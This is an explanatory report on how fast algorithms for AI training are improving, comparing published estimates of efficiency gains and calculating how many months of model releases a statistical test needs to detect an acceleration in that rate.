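# Statistical detectability of an acceleration in the rate of algorithmic progress in AI

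## Algorithmic progress, its doubling time and what counts as an acceleration

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation that developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and training data. Because it includes better data, some researchers prefer the name "software progress". Developers can also improve their models by using more computation in training ("training compute", counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure, and it is even harder to tell whether that rate has risen. An observer outside the AI companies may need months or years of data to tell.

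Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image recognition. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. They held accuracy fixed because a ratio of compute is easier to interpret than a gain in accuracy. Going from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is much harder than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points.

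For language models there is a geometric version. Plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, for models that share one recipe, and the points lie roughly on a rising straight line. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, since each level of capability now takes less compute. Anson Ho uses this picture in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

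C = k log F + b

where C is a capability score that they estimate from many benchmarks (standard tests), F is training compute, k is the capability that each unit of log compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. Progress is a rise in b while k stays where it is. If b rises by Δb, the same capability needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

In their data, k averages 0.168. Suppose a new recipe raises capability by 0.35 at the same compute, about the gap on their scale between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The efficiency gain is then exp(0.35/0.168), or about 8. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new recipe reaches the capability that the old one would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

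This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which isn't always true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Ho's Epoch AI essay, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer can therefore show a larger efficiency gain just by training bigger models, without any new ideas.

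A doubling time of T months equals 12/T doublings per year, and n doublings per year multiply efficiency by 2^n. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a doubling time of about 8 months for language models, which is 1.5 doublings per year, or about 2.8 times per year. The 16 months for image recognition is 0.75 doublings per year, or about 1.7 times per year. Comparing speeds in "times per year" can be misleading because doubling the number of doublings squares the factor, so twice as fast as 2.8 times per year is 8 times per year, not 5.6.

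Doublings also add, which helps separate two things people often confuse, faster algorithmic progress and faster overall progress. If training compute grows by 1.5 doublings per year and efficiency by another 1.5, effective compute grows by 3. For effective compute to grow by 6 while training compute still grows by 1.5, efficiency has to grow by 4.5, three times its old rate. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates that efficiency would have to grow roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Capabilities can also improve faster because a company bought more chips, even if algorithmic progress has not sped up.

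### Level, rate and change of rate

An acceleration, in the strict sense, is a lasting rise in the rate at which efficiency grows. Steady growth of 1.5 doublings per year does not qualify, though it looks explosive on an ordinary plot and people often call it accelerating. On a logarithmic plot, steady growth is a straight line, and an acceleration bends that line upward. The date of the bend is called the break.

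The invented series in the table illustrates the difficulty. Efficiency grows by 1.5 doublings per year for two years and by 3 per year after that. A monitor measures it every six months, with an error of at most half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. All figures except the year are in doublings.

| Year | True level | Measured level | Measured gain in half a year | Change in that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
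| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | | |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.65 | +1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.95 | −0.05 | −1.70 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 1.45 | +1.50 |
| 2.5 | 4.50 | 4.30 | 0.90 | −0.55 |
| 3.0 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 1.80 | +0.90 |

The rise in the level is obvious. The rate is less clear, since the half-yearly gains range from −0.05 to 1.80, though over the first two years they average 1.6 doublings per year, close to the true rate. The last column is useless. Without errors, it would be zero everywhere except for +0.75 at year 2.5, when the true gain doubled. Instead, it shows two large rises before then and a fall at year 2.5.

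Subtraction makes an acceleration harder to detect. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two readings has an error of √2σ, about 1.4σ, and the change from one difference to the next has an error of √6σ, about 2.4σ. The signal, meanwhile, shrinks from six doublings to three quarters of one. Averaging over longer stretches makes the change easier to see, with a measured rate of 1.6 per year before the break and 2.7 after it. But the data for those stretches take time to accumulate, and a monitor has to know or guess where the break lies to calculate the averages.

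### Jumps, bends and catching up

A single invention can also raise efficiency all at once without changing the rate of progress afterwards. According to Ho's essay, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, or 2.2 years of progress at 1.5 doublings per year. A straight line fitted across such a jump overstates the rate for a good while afterwards. If the rate instead doubled from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year, progress would take 2.2 years to get equally far ahead of the old trend, and the lead would then keep growing. With only a few noisy data points after the suspected change, a jump and a faster rate can look much alike.

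*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. So a trend that looks smooth over a decade may come mostly from two inventions whose benefits grew gradually as training runs got larger.

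Aaron Scher, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model has already shown. Frontier progress is the rate at which better algorithms raise the best capability anyone can reach, for a given growth in compute. Researchers can measure catch-up directly from release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they need a counterfactual, such as what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with vastly more compute, which they have to extrapolate from families of smaller models.

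The speeds can differ a lot. Scher compares two Qwen models, the later of which scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute and came out about seven and a half months after the earlier one. That is 5.3 doublings per year. Followers have advantages that leaders lack, because they can train on the output of stronger models, for example through distillation, and they already know that the result is possible. Faster catch-up might therefore mean only that distillation has improved, while a real speed-up inside a leading company might not show among its followers for some time.

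### False alarms, power and detection lag

A test for acceleration is a rule for deciding from data whether progress has accelerated. One such rule is to report an acceleration when the half-yearly gain rises by more than one doubling. Applied to the invented series, it wrongly reports accelerations at years 1.0 and 2.0 and reports nothing in the year after the real break. A rule's false alarm rate is how often it reports an acceleration when none has happened.

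Raising the threshold to two doublings removes both false alarms, but the real change was only 0.75 doublings, so the test would almost never detect it. A test's power is the probability that it reports an acceleration of a given size when one has occurred. Its detection lag is the time between the start of the acceleration and the report.

On the same data, a monitor who wants fewer false alarms must accept less power or a longer lag. Less noise, meaning less scatter of individual models around the trend, can improve all three. Large accelerations are also easier to detect than small ones. A claim that a method can detect an acceleration within a given number of months means little without a false alarm rate, a power and the size of the acceleration.

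### Who is watching, and why

Most of the public measurements come from small research organisations. Epoch AI tracks gains in compute efficiency and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR evaluates AI systems and measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the time human experts take to do tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. These organisations see models and their benchmark scores after companies release the models, and have rough estimates of training compute for some.

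Compute is the weakest part of the data. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues built their capability scale from 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models, but they had to estimate k, the value of extra compute, from just 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama. Good capability scores are enough to study whether capabilities are improving faster, but studying whether algorithms are improving faster also requires good compute figures.

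Closer access is rare. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning.

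People want to know about an acceleration mainly because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025, but adds that full self-improvement is not inevitable. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI could do all of this research, software might improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Such an acceleration would not be visible in counts of chips and data centres.

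An acceleration would also undercut rules that govern AI through hardware, as most proposals do according to Eth and Davidson. For example, a rule might require safety tests above a certain amount of training compute. At 1.5 doublings per year, a capability that takes exactly that amount today will take an eighth of it in two years. At 3 doublings per year, it will take an eighth in one year. Anthropic's safety policy refers to the speed-up itself, with a threshold at a doubling of the pace of capability progress due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met in November 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

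Whether such a speed-up would cause further acceleration depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, improvements in the AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives r a median of 1.2 and puts the chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least initially, after a first speed-up at about 60%. But its range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, extends well below 1, so the acceleration could also fade.

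The argument against the loop is that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest past advances could not just be scaled up from small versions and took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and recombine it. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains also make experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Ho leans towards the view that compute is a bottleneck, but doesn't think it is strong enough to rule out the loop, and suspects that it applies less to progress from better data.

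If the loop is strong, the trend should keep steepening. If compute limits the loop, the trend might steepen once and then stay at the new slope, or flatten again before a slow test detects the change.

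## Published estimates of the rate and their margins of error

Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at 2 to 6 times per year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. The compute needed for a given capability would fall to a tenth in 3.3 years at 2 times per year, but in less than seven months at 60 times per year.

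Researchers infer nearly all of these figures from existing models' release dates, test scores and estimated training compute. Some fit a formula that relates scores to compute and time. Others pick one level of capability and track the least compute developers need to reach it.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is a formula for how a language model's errors shrink as its developers make it larger and train it on more text. In their 2024 paper, the starting point for most later work, Ho and colleagues began with the scaling law

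L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants.

To add time, they treated each year of better algorithms as if it had enlarged N and D by a fixed percentage:

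L = (A/N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and d capture the speed of progress. The formula omits E because the data provided little information about it and leaving it out barely changed the results. Each additional year lowers the loss as much as a certain increase in size would. Effective model size therefore doubles every (α/a) ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/d) ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

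Ho and colleagues collected scores for over 400 models on three standard sets of text and had enough information to use 231 of the models, which dated from 2012 to 2023. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by how well it predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had fitted a similar formula to image recognition in 2022 and got 9 months.

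The central estimate of the doubling time for language models has stayed at about 8 months, but its margin of error has grown. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times per year. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula already widened that interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The abstract of Ho and colleagues' conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. After a recalculation with updated data, Ho's Epoch AI essay reported a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times per year. This is a doubling time of about 2 to 21 months, nearly the same range as the conference version's 90% interval.

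The main statistical problem is that newer models are usually bigger. If every model were exactly five times the size of those from the year before, no formula could separate the effect of size from the effect of date. The correlation in real data is weaker, but Ho and colleagues say it makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho's essay calls "clearly false". According to the essay, Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

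### Fixing a capability level and tracking the least compute

The other method, which Ho's essay calls "lines on a graph", needs no scaling law. It starts with a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and selects each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those models' training compute against their release dates. The slope is the rate of progress.

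This method is easy to follow, but each line has very few points. According to Ho's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the training compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold per month, or about 240-million-fold per year. That figure is implausible, but the same kind of accident can affect lines that look more reasonable.

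Scher applied the method in December 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Twelve capability levels had enough data to fit a line, and their rates ranged from 2 to 30,000 times per year, with a median of 16. Scher chose weights by judgement and calculated a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, which came to 57, rounded to 60. No line had more than eight models, and three had only two, but Scher gave those three no weight in the average.

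The line that falls 30,000-fold per year starts with Grok 3, released in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same level with far less estimated compute, but this difference is not due to a tenfold improvement in algorithms during that week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls by a factor of more than 3,000 per year.

Some critics object that a few compute-heavy models inflate the figure of 60. They say Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 to make up for weaker algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach a level, later models look like a large improvement even if better developers already had more efficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they don't explain most of the result. The median is still the safer figure,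 because the average is not very stable if removing two of about 80 models lowers it by almost a quarter.

Errors in the compute estimates also bias this method in one direction. It keeps the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model at that level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times per year because a couple of models had wrong compute figures. Scher's overall judgement, which also draws on other work, is that catch-up progress is 20 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This doesn't measure how fast the leading companies' best methods are improving.

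### The estimates from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from the line C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its compute, and b is the quality of its recipe. They first estimated k, the value of extra compute, within families of models that share a recipe. They then subtracted k log F from each model's score to get b, and found that b rose by 0.297 per year among the leading models. Dividing by their average k of 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold per year.

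The three Llama families behind that average give different estimates. The original Llama models give a k of 0.18 and a rate of 5 times per year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 (1 to 10), and Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20 (7 to 50). A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to leave it out.

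*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a possible explanation. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same body of text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Some of the compute used to train the largest model may therefore have improved it less than it could have, which would lower k.

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by METR's time horizon. They assumed that it grows by γ percent for every 1% increase in effective compute. Writing g for yearly growth in natural logarithms, the rate of algorithmic progress is then

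g(algorithms) = g(time horizon)/γ − g(training compute)

One paper estimates γ at about 0.45 from just two model families, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Its estimate of the rate is 3.5 times per year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37.

The subtraction makes the answer sensitive to small errors. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, training compute grows 4.5 times per year and γ is 0.454, the formula gives 1.19/0.454 − 1.50 = 1.11, or about 3 times per year. If γ is really 0.41, about 10% lower, the result is 1.39, or 4 times per year, which is about 25% more doublings per year.

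In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured progress by the price of running a model through a benchmark instead of by training compute. They fitted the logarithm of that price to the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. To separate better algorithms from price competition, they used models that anyone can download and run, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was 3.2 times per year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3 times per year (1.4 to 7.9) on a set of competition mathematics problems.

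These results concern the cost of using a model, which can fall without any change in the cost of training one. For example, developers can spend more on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists Gundlach and colleagues' figure (a halving time of 7½ months) alongside Epoch AI's (8 months) and a guess of about 4 times per year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (6 months). The closeness of these figures is weaker support than it appears, because one describes running costs, another describes the first stage of training up to 2023, and the third is a guess.

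Ho's own best guess in the February 2026 essay is 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most of the formula-based estimates, partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Too little public data exists on post-training compute to estimate that part directly. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

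The newest estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which combines four published rates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' price result because the paper's analysis requires a rate for running models. The other half is split equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month estimate for image recognition (95% interval 4 to 25 months), and the part of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that does not depend on the scale of training.

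Tadepalli's combined range is probably too narrow. Its width is an average of the four sources' widths, so it ignores how much the sources disagree. The scale-independent rate is only about 1.1 times per year, well outside the range. Tadepalli does say that estimates differ by an order of magnitude and that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration.

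The table gives each estimate in doublings per year as well, since an acceleration is a change in that number.

| Source | Data | Method | Times per year (interval) | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, as recalculated | Language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 3 (1.5–64, 95%) | 1.4 (0.6–6.0) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scores; k from 12 Llama models | C = k log F + b | 6 (1–50, across families) | 2.6 (0–5.6) |
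| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons; γ from two model families | Horizon growth minus compute growth | 3.5 (1.9–37, 95%) | 1.8 (1.0–5.2) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 35 price points for downloadable models | Price of running a benchmark at a given score | 3.2 (1.5–6.8, 90%) | 1.7 (0.6–2.8) |
| Scher, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute at fixed capability, then judgement | 20 (2–200, 80%) | 4.3 (1.0–7.6) |
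| Ho's essay, 2026 | Review of published estimates | Judgement | 10 (2–50, 80%) | 3.3 (1.0–5.6) |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Four published rates | Weighted average | 2.5 (1.5–7.5, 95%) | 1.3 (0.6–2.9) |

All the estimates indicate progress, most of them several-fold each year. But they don't show that progress has sped up, even though some of the highest figures come from the most recent models. Scher's figure is higher than the one from 2024, but it includes post-training, uses different tests and measures catch-up. Any of these differences could explain why it is higher.

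### Where the width comes from

The intervals are wide partly because there are few models. Ho and colleagues left all the Transformers out of their 2024 dataset in one test, which removed nearly half of the models. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, too wide to be useful. (A negative doubling time means that algorithms were getting worse.) The test still included more than 100 models, far more than anyone has for a single recent year with good compute figures.

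Uncertainty about compute also adds to the margin of error. If an outside estimate of a model's compute is off by a factor of two, the estimate of its efficiency is off by one doubling, which is eight months of progress at 1.5 doublings per year. Such errors matter less across many models and years, but when two models are only a few months apart, they can easily be larger than the real change.

The estimate also depends on k, which varies from 0.12 to 0.20 between the Llama families. Across that range, the implied rate falls from a factor of 20 per year to a factor of 4. More capability scores would not do much to narrow the range, which would require more families of models that share a training recipe, with known compute for each size.

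The choice of method matters about as much. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the main approach gives 6 times per year, while following the models with the best recipes instead of those with the highest capabilities gives 9. According to Ho's essay, an ordinary regression gives 20 (7 to 40), and the least-compute method gives 10, with results from 2 to 400. The price estimates depend heavily on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2 times per year uses only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. With all downloadable models, the hardware-adjusted figure on the same benchmark is 0.85, which would mean slightly worse algorithms each year, though its interval of 0.4 to 1.7 allows for some progress.

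And since some gains grow with the size of the training run, a rate measured at one scale may not apply at another.

### Comparing two periods

To detect an acceleration, an observer needs to estimate the rate in two periods. Suppose each estimate is as precise as the one in the 2024 preprint. Its 95% interval of 5 to 14 months per doubling equals 0.86 to 2.4 doublings per year. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.39 doublings per year. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.56.

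For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the true rise has to be about 2.5 times that standard error, or 1.4 doublings per year. Starting from 1.5 doublings per year, the rate would have to nearly double before a comparison of two eleven-year windows could reliably detect the increase.

Even a near doubling of the rate may be too small to detect. The interval is lopsided, and if errors grow in proportion to the rate, the same calculation requires an increase by a factor of about 2.5. With the conference version's interval of 2 to 22 months, the smallest detectable rise by the first calculation is almost 6 doublings per year, which would take the rate from 1.5 to more than 7, an increase by a factor of about five.

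Ho and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but only slightly except for 2017, where the difference was very pronounced. They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that they could have missed a weaker one because their approach was "statistically under-powered". Trying five cutoffs also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance.

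In another respect, the calculation with two independent windows is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors in the two periods are unrelated. In practice the observer would use the same method in both, so some of the errors would be the same.

The clearest case is k. The rate of progress is the yearly change in b divided by k. If the yearly change is Δb₁ in the first period and Δb₂ in the second, the ratio of the rates is

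(Δb₂/k) / (Δb₁/k) = Δb₂/Δb₁

and k has dropped out. An observer who doesn't know whether algorithms improve 4 or 20 times per year might still be able to tell that the rate has doubled.

The cancellation is not quite complete, because b depends on k. Researchers get b by subtracting k log F from capability, so a wrong k attributes too much or too little of the capability to compute. In an invented example, capability on the *Rosetta Stone* scale rises by 0.6 per year in the first period and 0.9 per year in the second. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year throughout, which is the current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

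| Assumed k | Doublings per year, first period | Doublings per year, second period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.168 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Depending on k, the first rate ranges from 2.0 to 4.9 doublings per year, but the ratio ranges only from 1.7 to 2.1. As long as compute grows at a steady pace, any positive k gives an acceleration here.

If the growth of compute changes, k matters again, and an observer who is unsure of k may be unable to tell whether algorithmic progress sped up or slowed down. Suppose compute in the second period grows by a factor of 25 per year instead of 5, with the same capability scores. A k of 0.12 then implies that algorithmic progress sped up by about a quarter, while a k of 0.20 implies that it slowed by 8%.

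A constant proportional error in compute estimates doesn't affect the estimated rate of progress. If researchers overestimate every model's compute by a factor of two, every efficiency estimate is off by one doubling, but the slope is right in both periods. If the overestimate grows by the same factor each year, the estimated rates for both periods are too low by the same number of doublings per year, so the difference between them is still right but their ratio is wrong.

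Random errors for individual models, scatter from having few models, and errors that start or change between the two periods don't cancel. For example, most of Scher's compute figures leave out post-training. This matters little while post-training is a small share of the total. But if it went from almost nothing to half of all training compute within a year, the figures would miss half the compute by the end. Algorithms would then seem to have gained an extra doubling that year, which on a graph would look just like the start of an acceleration.

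## How long a statistical test needs in the simplest case

The scatter of individual models doesn't cancel between two periods, so a monitor has to wait until a faster trend stands out from that scatter. The wait is easiest to calculate if the monitor knows the old trend exactly, knows the date on which it may have changed, and has data whose noise is independent from one model to the next. Real monitors have none of these advantages, so the waits below, which are calculated from stated assumptions rather than measured, are closer to minimums than to forecasts.

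### The test and its formula

Let t be the number of years since the suspected break. A model released after the break has an efficiency, in doublings, of

y = y₀ + gt + δt + noise

Here y₀ is the level of the old trend at the break, g is the old rate in doublings per year, and δ is the rise in the rate. If nothing has changed, δ is zero. The noise has a standard deviation of σ doublings. Because the monitor knows y₀ and g, it can subtract the old trend and keep only each model's lead over it:

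x = δt + noise

Any one model gives an estimate of δ, namely x/t, but the early models are almost worthless. If a model comes out one month after the break, noise of one doubling causes an error of 12 doublings per year in the estimated slope. For a model that comes out after a year, the same noise causes an error of 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, therefore gives later models more weight:

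estimated δ = Σtx / Σt²

The sums run over all the models released since the break. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is σ²/Σt². If r usable models come out per year at a steady pace, Σt² after T years is about rT³/3, so

variance of estimated δ ≈ 3σ²/(rT³)

(In this formula r is a number of models, not the returns to research.)

Information about the slope grows with the cube of T because the number of models grows in proportion to T and their average squared distance from the break grows in proportion to T². Waiting twice as long therefore gives eight times as much information, and seven eighths of it comes from the second half of the wait.

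The test reports an acceleration when the estimated δ is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the rate has not risen, this happens 5% of the time. For the test to have a power of 80%, the true δ has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.49 standard errors in total. Call that total z. Setting δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives the detection lag:

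T = (3z²σ² / (rδ²))^(1/3)

T is the earliest time at which a single test has an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration. Weighting the same models differently would not make T earlier, because least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the data when the noise is independent and equally large for every model.

### A doubling of the rate

Suppose algorithmic progress speeds up from 1.5 to 3 doublings per year, so that δ is 1.5. Six usable frontier models come out each year, and σ is one doubling. Then

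T = (3 × 2.49² × 1² / (6 × 1.5²))^(1/3) = (18.6/13.5)^(1/3) = 1.11 years

or about 13 months. By then, efficiency is 1.7 doublings above the old trend, a factor of about 3.2.

The formula treats models as coming out continuously, although only six or seven come out in that time. Counting them one by one gives nearly the same answer. If models come out in months 1, 3, 5 and so on, the seventh comes out in month 13 and raises the power from 68% to 85%.

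The test has a 19% chance of detecting the acceleration after six months, 39% after nine months, and 99% after a year and a half. A monitor who finds nothing at six months has learned very little, because a test that early would usually miss a real doubling.

A near doubling has happened before, at least for capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Six models a year is also roughly in line with the data. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, seven of them in 2025. But two of those seven, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that spend longer on each answer, so they add less independent evidence than two new models would. Measuring algorithmic progress also requires a reasonable estimate of each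 model's training compute.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column lets efficiency jump at the break as well as grow faster afterwards.

| Case | σ, in doublings | Models per year | New rate, in doublings per year | Lag, in months | Lag if a jump is possible, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| Half the noise | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
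| Twice the noise | 2 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 34 |
| Half as many models | 1 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 27 |
| Twice as many models | 1 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 1.5-fold acceleration | 1 | 6 | 2.25 | 21 | 34 |
| Fourfold acceleration | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The lag varies with the two-thirds power of σ and the inverse cube root of r, so halving the noise shortens it by 37%, but doubling the number of models shortens it by only 21%. To halve the lag, a monitor would need eight times as many models or about a third of the noise.

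Doubling δ, the number of doublings per year that the acceleration adds, shortens the lag by 37%, just as halving the noise does. A 1.5-fold acceleration adds half as many doublings per year as a twofold one, so it takes 21 months to detect instead of 13. A larger acceleration is detected sooner, but efficiency is further above the old trend by then. When the test reaches 80% power, efficiency is 1.3 doublings above the old trend after a 1.5-fold acceleration and 2.4 doublings above it after a fourfold one.

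Because δ is measured in doublings, the lag depends on the old rate, which is uncertain. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's central estimate is that algorithms were already improving sixfold per year (2.6 doublings). If that is right, doubling the rate would add 2.6 doublings per year, and the lag would be about 9 months with everything else as in the main example.

A stricter test adds only four months to the lag. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%, z rises from 2.49 to 3.61 and the lag from 13 months to 17. Both lags apply to a single test on a date chosen in advance. Repeated testing and an unknown break date each make the lag longer.

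### Allowing for a jump

The 13-month test also assumes that efficiency was exactly on the old trend when the break occurred. If it was not, a jump in efficiency can look like a faster rate. Suppose efficiency jumps by one doubling and then grows at the old rate. After 13 months, the fitted slope would exceed the old rate by about 1.35 doublings per year on average, nearly as much as if the rate had really doubled. The test would give a false positive about 72% of the time.

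To guard against this, the monitor can estimate the size of the jump along with the slope:

x = J + δt + noise

J is the jump, in doublings. The fitted line no longer has to start at zero, so a high value of x late in the period is not evidence of a faster rate unless the early values are lower. Information about the slope now comes from each model's distance from the middle of the period instead of its distance from the break. The sum of those squared distances is about rT³/12, so

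variance of estimated δ ≈ 12σ²/(rT³)

The variance is four times as large as before, so the lag is longer by a factor of the cube root of four, about 1.59. In the main example, it increases from 13 months to 21.

Climate scientists use the same result. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) calculates how many years of monthly readings it takes to detect a trend in quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. It also estimates both the starting level and the slope. For independent noise, the variance of the slope estimate is approximately σ²/n³ after n years, which is the formula above with 12 readings per year. The paper requires the estimate to exceed two standard errors with 90% probability, which makes z about 3.3. By that standard, the AI example would take about 26 months instead of 21.

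Their own waits are much longer. With monthly noise of 10%, detecting a trend of 5% per decade takes 16 years of data, even if the noise is independent. That noise equals 20 years of the trend. In the AI example, σ equals only eight months of the extra progress, so the wait is months or a couple of years instead of decades.

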